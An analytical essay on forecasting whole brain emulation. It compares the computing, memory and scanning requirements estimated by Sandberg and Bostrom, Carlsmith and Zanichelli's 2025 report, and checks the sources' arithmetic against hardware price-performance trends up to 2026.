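Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a part could be defined. They adapted the list from a scheme that John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The two coarsest levels describe the brain as modules or connected regions, and the finest includes quantum interactions. The roadmap gives no processing figure for those three. For each of the others, the processing demand is the number of entities times the operations needed to update each one times the updates per second.

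| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | Time step | Demand (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10 ms | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 10^15 connections | 1 ms | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10^15 compartments | 0.1 ms | 10^22 |
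| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 concentrations | 0.1 ms | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 0.1 ms | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also how proteins have assembled | 10^20 states | 0.1 ms | 10^27 |
| 9. Locations of complexes | Also the internal geometry of cells | 10^21 states | 1 microsecond | 10^30 |
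| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^-15 s | 10^43 |

Two of these totals don't match the roadmap's own assumptions. The roadmap allows ten operations per update for a spiking network, and 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 is 10^19, ten times the printed figure. For electrophysiology, it assumes 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies by 10,000 time steps a second. If "per millisecond" is right, the total should be 10^21. With both changes, electrophysiology needs a hundred times as much computing power as a spiking network, rather than the ten thousand times implied by the printed figures. Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", so the discrepancies don't discredit the exercise, but they affect the comparison between the two levels that matter most.

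In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, even if levels 4 and 5 were enough for later ones. Fiala argued that a model coarser than level 4 would lose what is specific to an individual brain. Fiala also argued that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to fully capture what ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and random variation at synapses contribute to the brain's computing.

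The middle levels are also a compromise between two difficulties. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its designers have to understand what each brain region computes, which is most of what neuroscience has yet to discover. A very fine model needs only physics and chemistry that scientists know fairly well, but no computer could run it. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds, and at best a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

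Whether a middle level would work depends on what physicists call scale separation. Physicists can accurately predict how a laser's light grows and fades without tracking its atoms, because the light and the atoms change on very different scales. Turbulent fluid has no such gap, so a model that leaves out the small eddies predicts the large ones incorrectly. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has such a gap at some level between atoms and whole regions, and they acknowledge that brain emulation is infeasible if it doesn't. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, since experiments have shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

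A poll can't settle how much detail an emulation needs, and this one included only people who had accepted an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation. Researchers could settle the question by building the most detailed model they can of a small nervous system, removing one kind of detail at a time, and noting when the behaviour starts to go wrong. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question. They list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and direct electrical junctions between neurons among the features that may matter. The entity counts in the table are based at least loosely on anatomy, but which row to use is still a matter of opinion.

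### Matching the brain's performance

Carlsmith's estimate is the most widely used recent one, and it is much lower than the roadmap's middle levels. He judged that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed below 10%.

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance, and it gave the range he found most plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The second scales up from estimates for the retina or the visual cortex. The third sets an upper limit using the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics requires for computation. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, is based on how much information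 the brain's parts can send one another. He warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low figures and that neuroscience has no consensus on how much computation is needed.

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does. An emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal workings, which a machine that only matches its performance need not do. Even the models behind his preferred range need only enough detail to perform tasks, and might leave out whatever distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

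Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore suits forecasts of machine learning, and Open Philanthropy wanted it partly for Ajeya Cotra's work on the computing needed to train AI. A forecaster who uses it to predict when brain emulation will arrive is assuming that emulating a brain takes no more computing power than matching its abilities some other way. AI might also need less than this estimate if its design is better than the brain's.

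### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to run two models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which accumulate incoming current, slowly lose it, and fire when they reach a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments and tracks the flow of ions through each compartment's membrane. It also includes synapses that briefly grow stronger or weaker after use.

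*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web summary of the report, gives about 10^19 FLOP/s as the requirement for emulating a human brain in real time. Secondary accounts give 1.4 × 10^19 for the detailed scenario. Nearly all of this computation is needed to simulate synapses, of which the neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion. Updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds requires about 1.6 × 10^18 updates a second, or roughly 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at only eight operations per update.

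This is a thousandth of the roadmap's printed figure for electrophysiology, although both describe neurons with compartments and ion channels. Much of the difference comes from the number of compartments. The roadmap has 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, while the 2025 scenario has five per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work suggesting that two to five are enough in many situations, but warn that realistic models could need hundreds.

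Neither scenario is an upper bound on the computing power needed, because both leave out glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits. They also leave out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation might hold a conversation but could not form new long-term memories.

The report's estimates for the mouse brain show how easily such totals vary. A figure caption gives about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the web summary gives 5 to 10 × 10^15. The caption's estimate is the number of neurons multiplied by roughly the computation that the neuron models alone require per neuron. It probably omits the synapses, so the higher estimate is safer to use.

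### Memory and the movement of data

In 1998 Bostrom expected processing speed to be harder to achieve than memory, because computers had kept a roughly constant ratio of one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he estimated that a brain needed less than one byte for each.

The ratio of memory to processing speed has since fallen sharply. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and ran at 41 trillion FLOP/s, or about a quarter of a byte for each operation per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use for comparison, is about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times the memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second. The speed at which data moves has also lagged behind processing speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth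 has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

Brain models run into the limits of memory bandwidth because each synapse needs so little arithmetic. The processor has to fetch a synapse's state, do a handful of operations, and put the state back. The web summary estimates that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. If a program read just one petabyte of it every 0.1 milliseconds, it would have to move 10^19 bytes a second. Carlsmith set this problem aside by assuming ample memory and bandwidth. He does mention, though, that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

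Storage estimates vary less than the literature suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the roadmap's range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The upper figure is for 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, but these multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The printed figure is too large by a factor of exactly 10^11, so the number of neurons may have been multiplied in twice. The corrected figure is close to the 10 petabytes that the roadmap's own table gives for electrophysiology.

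Programmers can avoid much of the data movement by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. For a neuron that fires between 0.5 and 4 times a second, updating its synapses 10,000 times a second takes thousands of times more work than this event-driven method. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the method could cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even with detailed neurons that still need constant updating.

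Their figures suggest a smaller saving for the detailed scenario. They estimate that simulating a neuron takes up to 4 million FLOP/s, so 86 billion neurons would need about 3.4 × 10^17. That is roughly a thirtieth of 10^19, and handling synapses more efficiently would not reduce it. The saving could be larger with simple neurons, but in a densely connected network with high firing rates, keeping track of all the signals can take as much computation as the method saves. The event-driven method also doesn't reduce the storage requirement, because the computer must still hold every synapse in memory.

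### The largest simulations so far

The largest simulation by number of neurons has as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The model used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and four types of synapse. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and up to 119 seconds at higher firing rates.

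Memory determined how many neurons each GPU could hold. Zanichelli and colleagues report 16 gigabytes per GPU, or about 224 terabytes in total, which is less than five bytes per synapse. The model was also sparser than a brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a later paper on the same platform, puts the adult brain at a thousand trillion synapses, about twenty times as many as the model had. The model had less than a third of the synapses estimated for the neocortex alone.

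An earlier simulation by Yamazaki and colleagues covered only the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The simulation had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed for event-driven processing, can hold about 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is more neurons than a mouse has, but little more than 1% as many as a human has. Researchers have modelled mouse cortical circuits with far more biophysical detail per cell, but they had to infer much of the wiring by algorithm. Zanichelli and colleagues also class this work as proof of concept.

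The 86-billion-neuron model isn't an emulation, mainly because its wiring doesn't match any person's brain. Its builders used brain scans to estimate how many neurons lay in each cube of tissue three millimetres across, and how likely any two cubes were to be connected. They then generated the individual connections at random according to those probabilities.

After the builders adjusted the model's parameters, its activity correlated with a volunteer's brain scans at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received input. This is weak evidence that the model works as the brain does, because the scans measure blood oxygen averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds, and very different circuits could produce the same averages. Yamazaki's team tested the cerebellum model more specifically, but only on one reflex, which steadies the eyes. The model's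 neurons fired at rates within the range recorded in animals.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, at least simple spiking neurons, and timing fine enough to follow individual signals. The human-scale model meets the requirements for neuron count and spiking but not the one for the synapse map. Models of the fruit fly brain have only about 140,000 neurons and can run on a single GPU, but their wiring comes from a real fly. They have correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits respond.

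## Turning a hardware trend into a date

To turn a computing requirement into a date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: how much computing power is available now, and how long it takes to double. If growth is steady, then

Years to wait = doubling time × log2 (required power / power available now)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. A machine that has to become eight times as fast needs three doublings, which take four and a half years at 18 months each. Nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs. "Available" can mean the best machine in the world or whatever a research group can afford, and different measures of computing power double at very different rates.

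### Bostrom's dates from 1998

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He used two doubling times, the standard 18 months and the 12 months suggested by the newest data. For the computing power required, he used Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second and his own upper estimate of 10^17.

| Required operations per second | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
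|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | |

The printed dates for the upper estimate are a year or two later than his inputs imply, apparently because he calculated them from the unrounded figure, 2.5 × 10^17, which reproduces his dates exactly (last row). Readers can find this small slip only because he stated his inputs.

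The extrapolation did well as a forecast of the world's best hardware. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, so the lower requirement was met within the period he had forecast. In 2000 he had relayed IBM's expectation of a machine four times as fast by about 2005, so shorter-term forecasts by the people building the computers weren't necessarily better. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the current record as 2.198 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second, set by LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. From 1.5 × 10^12 in 1997, that is 20.5 doublings in 28.5 years, or one every 17 months, which is between the two rates he used.

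Besides hardware, the forecast required neuroscientists to know enough about the brain's wiring and learning rules for engineers to copy its basic principles, without necessarily modelling it realistically. He estimated that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012, and introduced the estimate as "a wild guess". He was optimistic because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and better electrodes and scanners were on the way, but he did not explain how he got from those reasons to fifteen years. He also named no result that would show that the principles were known, so the guess is hard to score even now.

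The guess also matters more than the supercomputer arithmetic, because with enough hardware by 2004, the date for human-level AI would have depended entirely on the guess. By the time of his March 2008 postscript, computers had passed the lower requirement on schedule, but he still put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

### The roadmap's two columns

Ten years after Bostrom's paper, Sandberg and Bostrom repeated the exercise for a fixed budget. For each level of detail in their roadmap, they estimated when $1 million would buy a computer able to run a human brain in real time, giving one date for each of two hardware trends.

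The cautious column is based on the prices of ordinary computers. Instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, and floating-point speed per dollar every 6.4 years. The optimistic column is based on supercomputers, whose speed had grown tenfold every 3.7 years since 1993.

| | Spiking neurons (10^18 FLOP/s) | Electrophysiology (10^22 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, $1 million | 2042 | 2068 |
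| Optimistic, $1 million | 2019 | 2033 |
| Cautious, $1 billion | 2023 | 2049 |
| Optimistic, $1 billion | 2008 | 2022 |

The dates for $1 billion follow their instruction to subtract 19.1 years from the cautious column and 11.1 from the optimistic one, because a thousand times the money immediately buys three tenfold gains in hardware capacity.

The 2008 date in the last row is impossible. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer in June 2008, cost about $100 million and reached roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At that price, $1 billion would have bought 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the optimistic column requires for that year. The column appears to assume that $1 million bought Roadrunner's full speed. A formula in an appendix to the roadmap scales Roadrunner's speed to the budget correctly. It gives 2026 for spiking neurons and 2041 for electrophysiology with $1 million, and 2015 and 2030 with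 $1 billion. The printed optimistic dates are therefore seven or eight years too early on the roadmap's own assumptions.

This column has a second problem. The 3.7-year figure describes how fast the most powerful machines improved, and the list it came from had no prices. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that supercomputers were improving faster than single processors, probably because builders kept adding processors. Adding processors costs money, so treating that growth as a fall in price counts larger budgets as cheaper computing.

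Even the cautious column could have been more pessimistic. When they fitted floating-point speed per dollar directly, with sparser data, they got a tenfold time of 7.7 years, which would have moved the cautious date for spiking neurons from 2042 to about 2050. They also thought the tenfold time for instructions per dollar could be between 3.5 and 8.7 years. Under their formula, that range gives dates from 2029 to 2062 for spiking neurons, but the table lists only one year.

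### What the money buys in 2026

Eighteen years later, both columns can be checked against a price list. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI hardware gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or $68,035 per chip, including its share of the server's cost. At that price, $1 million buys the equivalent of 14.7 chips.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) lists the B300 at 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives a slightly lower 4-bit figure, 1.35 × 10^16. The 16-bit and 32-bit rows below assume that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, as it usually does.

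All of these speeds are for the chip's matrix units, which only multiply and add blocks of numbers. A program that can't arrange its work in such blocks has to use the ordinary arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that matrix units had raised 16-bit speeds roughly tenfold, with a similar pattern at 32 bits, so the first row is a rough estimate made by dividing by ten.

| Arithmetic | $1 million buys (FLOP/s) | $1 billion buys (FLOP/s) |
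|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | about 10^15 | about 10^18 |
| 32-bit, matrix units | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 3.3 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 6.6 × 10^16 | 6.6 × 10^19 |
| 4-bit, matrix units | 2.1 × 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^20 |

These figures assume theoretical peak performance at asking prices, and the billion-dollar column leaves out the building, the power supply and most of the network. But the roadmap's budget is in 2007 dollars, and adjusting it for inflation would buy perhaps 60% more hardware. Neither correction changes the verdicts.

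The optimistic column's forecast of 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million by 2019 was wrong. In 2026, $1 million buys a fifth of that at 4 bits and a thirtieth at 16 bits. According to TOP500, LineShine is only the fifth system of any price to reach 10^18 on the ranking's standard test. The corrected version, which reaches 10^18 in 2026, is also too fast, though only by a factor of five at 4 bits.

The cautious column has held up. Its formula predicts that $1 million will buy about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in late 2026. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic falls slightly short of that, while matrix arithmetic exceeds the prediction by a factor of five at 32 bits and eleven at 16 bits. The column also predicted that $1 billion would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by about 2023, which is roughly right for ordinary units and much too late for matrix units. Electrophysiology, at the printed 10^22, is out of reach at either budget, as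 the column predicted.

It is unsettled which row applies to a brain emulation, and this matters more than the choice of supplier or the exact price. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. A simulation that changes a neuron's voltage by a tiny amount every 0.1 milliseconds would lose most of those changes to rounding, so 4 bits seem far too few for the neurons, though they may be enough to store the strength of a synapse. Brain wiring is also sparse and irregular, which makes it a poor fit for matrix units. An emulation project might therefore be able to use only some of the enormous gains in low-precision matrix arithmetic that the AI industry has paid for.

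Memory per dollar has grown much more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom projected in the roadmap. They expected it to grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a spiking model by 2019. They considered processing the more serious obstacle, but memory is now further behind. At 270 gigabytes per chip, $1 million of B300 servers has about 4 terabytes of fast memory, one two-thousandth of the requirement, while its 16-bit speed is about a thirtieth of what is needed. Ordinary server memory is far cheaper, but it still sells for dollars per gigabyte, and buying 8,000 terabytes for $1 million would require a price of 12.5 cents. The memory shortage of 2026 has pushed prices further above that level.

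### Which trend to extend

Until about 2004, the choice of measure hardly mattered, because shrinking transistors made chips denser, faster and cheaper together. Chip designers have since found other ways to raise performance that don't show up in a count of transistors per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe chips that had grown close to the largest size that lithography machines can print, after which Nvidia began joining two in one package. They attribute much of the gain at low precision to matrix units. They also found that higher performance has generally come with higher prices and power use, which transistor density doesn't measure either.

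The measures now imply very different waiting times. The table shows how long a tenfold gain takes at each growth rate. At any steady rate, a tenfold gain takes 3.32 times as long as a doubling.

| Measure | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, optimistic | 86% | 3.7 |
| Roadmap, cautious | 44% | 6.4 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2008–2026 | 53% | 5.4 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |
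| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per dollar, 2007–2025 | 41% | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed per dollar, 2007–2025 | 31% | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPU memory per dollar, 2007–2025 | 9% | 27 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar, 2007–2025 | 8% | 31 |

The Epoch figure comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* and is the best current measure of what AI companies pay. Epoch used estimated sales of 24 kinds of chip to add up the computing power sold each quarter, then divided it by the money spent, in constant 2025 dollars. To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per number. The trend's 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, so a tenfold gain would take between 4.5 and 7.5 years.

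The record covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster would have expected a tenfold gain to take 40 years at the earlier rate, but a little over three at the later one.

The choice of chips matters too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically used, but every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. A tenfold gain takes about three years longer at the slower rate.

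Some popular figures are higher because they mix number formats. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they think it implausible that the gains from shorter numbers can continue. By contrast, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, because AI has little use for it. Supercomputer rankings and the roadmap's floating-point data both use a 64-bit test, so the trend Sandberg and Bostrom extended no longer describes the chips most buyers want.

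For brain emulation, the two memory rows are the most worrying, because memory speed may limit how fast a brain model runs. The rates divide memory by the price of the whole chip, so they overstate the problem for a designer who could buy memory separately. TOP500 also reports results from HPCG, a test designed to stress memory access. LineShine leads that ranking as well, at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1% of its headline speed and closer to the speed a program with scattered memory access could reach.

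### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

A project's computing power can grow because chips get cheaper or because somebody spends more. Chip prices can continue to fall for decades, but spending can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, while performance per dollar is growing by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first number by the second implies that spending is growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than half of the growth in computing power comes from larger budgets.

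Computation can get cheaper even as chip prices rise. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the newer chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

In 1998 Bostrom treated money as a minor factor. The US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as the record holder for $94 million, and he concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. Money is no longer a minor factor. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the data center's nominal total is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At the 2025 price that Epoch uses, that many H100s would cost $39 billion.

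This is 150 times the 10^19 FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human brain emulation. It also exceeds the roadmap's requirement for electrophysiology if the correct figure is 10^21, as the roadmap's stated assumptions suggest. Nobody could have predicted such a machine for the mid-2020s by extrapolating computing per dollar at any budget Sandberg and Bostrom considered, including the $1 billion they called a "Manhattan project".

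But that money went to AI, and nobody has offered a brain emulation project anything comparable. A forecaster who cites Colossus 2 as evidence that the hardware exists assumes that its owner would give it to an emulation project, or that another sponsor would pay tens of billions of dollars before seeing a working emulation. A project with $1 million still benefits only from improving price-performance.

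### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Exponential growth in computing must end eventually. The best-known physical limit comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat:

Minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. It applies to irreversible operations, whose inputs can't be recovered from their outputs. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 is irreversible if the machine keeps only the 5, because the inputs might have been 1 and 4. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle avoid the limit, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the best reversible circuits of their time still released a hundred times the theoretical minimum.

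Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A B300 draws 1,100 watts and performs about 2.3 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes 4.9 × 10^-13 joules, about 170 million times the bound. The room for improvement is smaller than this ratio suggests, because one multiplication erases many bits and a reliable circuit needs energy well above the minimum to keep thermal noise from flipping them.

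People have misjudged how soon this limit would matter. Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) predicted that chip density would reach it around 2021 or 2022, but that computing per dollar would keep improving by other means, tenfold per decade past 2030. So far, computing per dollar has improved faster than that. In 1998, Bostrom wrote that the silicon technology of the day would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He expected other techniques to replace it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and named several candidates, including the extreme ultraviolet lithography that chipmakers now use.

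Practical ceilings will probably apply before Landauer's does. *GATE* assumes a maximum of about 3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, nearly 150 times better than a B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best 16-bit performance per watt has been growing by 55% a year. At that pace, chips would reach the ceiling in about 11 years. *GATE* also allows operations per dollar to improve by five orders of magnitude over an H100, which would take 29 years at Epoch's rate. But the starting point is measured in 16-bit operations, and the ceiling seems to be measured in something closer to 4-bit ones. With 16 bits throughout, the remaining gain is nearer to 3.8 orders of magnitude, or 22 years from 2023. The model also treats electricity as the only running cost, at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, and according to its documentation, other bottlenecks may appear first.

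Energy use helps show which brain models are plausible. On B300 chips at 16 bits, 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 5 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data center. The roadmap's printed figure for electrophysiology would take 5 gigawatts, while the largest AI data centers are only approaching 1 gigawatt. Even at GATE's ceiling, the electrophysiology model would draw 33 megawatts, and at a cent per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost nearly $3 million a year. A date for running such a model on a $1 million machine, like the roadmap's 2068, doesn't mean much if a year's electricity costs nearly three times as much as the machine.

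Sandberg and Bostrom knew heat was a problem. They cited Erik DeBenedictis, who in 2004 had expected heat to become the main constraint on large parallel computers after another 10 to 20 years, and performance to level off somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. LineShine is at the bottom of that range. AI data centers have reached the top, but they compute at lower precision and draw hundreds of megawatts.

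Physical limits don't determine how long a trend will last before it reaches them. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He thought growth could continue after 2012, but that the past trend was no argument that it would. That limit was sensible, because growth did slow. The fastest supercomputer doubled in speed about every 13 months between 1997 and 2008, but every 20 months between 2008 and 2026. LineShine appeared almost six years later than the roadmap's 3.7-year trend predicted, an error that built up over only 18 years.

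Errors in the assumed growth rate compound, so they matter more the further ahead the forecast reaches. After 15 years, assuming tenfold growth every 3.7 years rather than every 6.4 changes the answer by a factor of 50. After 40 years, the factor is over 30,000. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, the semiconductor industry's roadmap gave fairly confident projections up to 2016 and listed the research problems to be solved up to 2022. Their cautious date for electrophysiology extends the curve 46 years past 2022. Sandberg's 2014 model at least allows for growth that levels off, by fitting an S-shaped curve as well as an exponential one.

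### What an order of magnitude is worth in years

Nobody knows the brain's computing requirement, and the growth rate also determines how far an error in estimating it would move the date. Bostrom estimated that a tenfold error would move his date by three to five years. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a shift of about five years and concluded that "exact numbers are not necessary".

The best argument for basing a forecast on hardware is that uncertainty about the required computing power, which would ruin most engineering projects, here means only a delay that a planner could tolerate. At Epoch's current rate, each additional order of magnitude takes 5.8 years. Starting from 16-bit arithmetic in late 2026, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2035, the 10^19 of Zanichelli and colleagues in about 2041, and 10^22 in about 2058, if the physical ceilings allow it.

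The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because estimates of the computing power required differ by many orders of magnitude. The roadmap's spiking and electrophysiological models are four orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to close at Epoch's rate of growth and 34 at the rate for 32-bit arithmetic. If memory is the constraint, a single order of magnitude could take 27 years. Converting orders of magnitude into years also works only while growth continues. Once computing per dollar stops improving, a model that needs ten times as much computing power as a buyer can afford will never become affordable on the same budget.

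Bayesian Investor's 2017 post shows how wide the range of dates can be when the uncertainty is carried through. It used requirements ranging from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s, which at 2015 prices meant machines costing between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour to run. It assumed that a serious buyer would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. The hardest requirement, combined with the lower of those prices and the slowest trend considered, gave a date of 2063, because the price had to fall tenfold four times from its 2015 level, at twelve years each time. With the easiest requirement, the hardware had already been affordable for more than a decade. A middling requirement of 10^19 FLOP/s gave a date of roughly 2017.

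Budgets can be converted into years in the same way. At Epoch's rate, a thousandfold increase in spending is equivalent to about 17 years of hardware progress, so a sponsor with $1 billion in 2026 can buy the computing power that $1 million might buy in 2044. That sponsor could already buy 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and about 4 petabytes of fast memory. On paper, both figures exceed the 2025 estimate for a human brain, but the sponsor would have no scan of a human brain to load into the hardware.

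## Scanning a brain and turning the scan into a running model

Moore's law does not cover scanning a brain or turning the scan into a running model. The speed of microscopes is known, so a forecaster can calculate how much scanning must improve, but nobody has established a rate of progress for modelling.

### From preserved tissue to a wiring map

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers treat a dead brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading.

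The images must show very small structures. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues give the usual requirement as 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 voxels.

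An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by infusing brain tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which stretches the tissue as it swells. One such method, LICONN, expands mouse cortex about sixteenfold and resolves details of roughly 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Researchers can also stain the expanded tissue with dyes that bind to particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes produce only greyscale images with little chemical information.

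The non-profit E11 Bio uses these stains to make proofreading easier. Its researchers inject viruses that make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which works as a barcode. Software can then match two fragments of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of microns. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did. But only living neurons can make the proteins, so the viruses would have to be present throughout a human donor's brain before death.

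### How long one human brain would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain about 440. At least three published figures can be used to estimate how long each would take to image. The Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two electron microscopes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about five years. The LICONN team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. The table converts each figure into a yearly rate, assuming that the LICONN microscope runs continuously.

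| Basis of the rate | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute plan | 1 | 440 | 1.2 million |
| LICONN | 1.3 | 330 | 890,000 |
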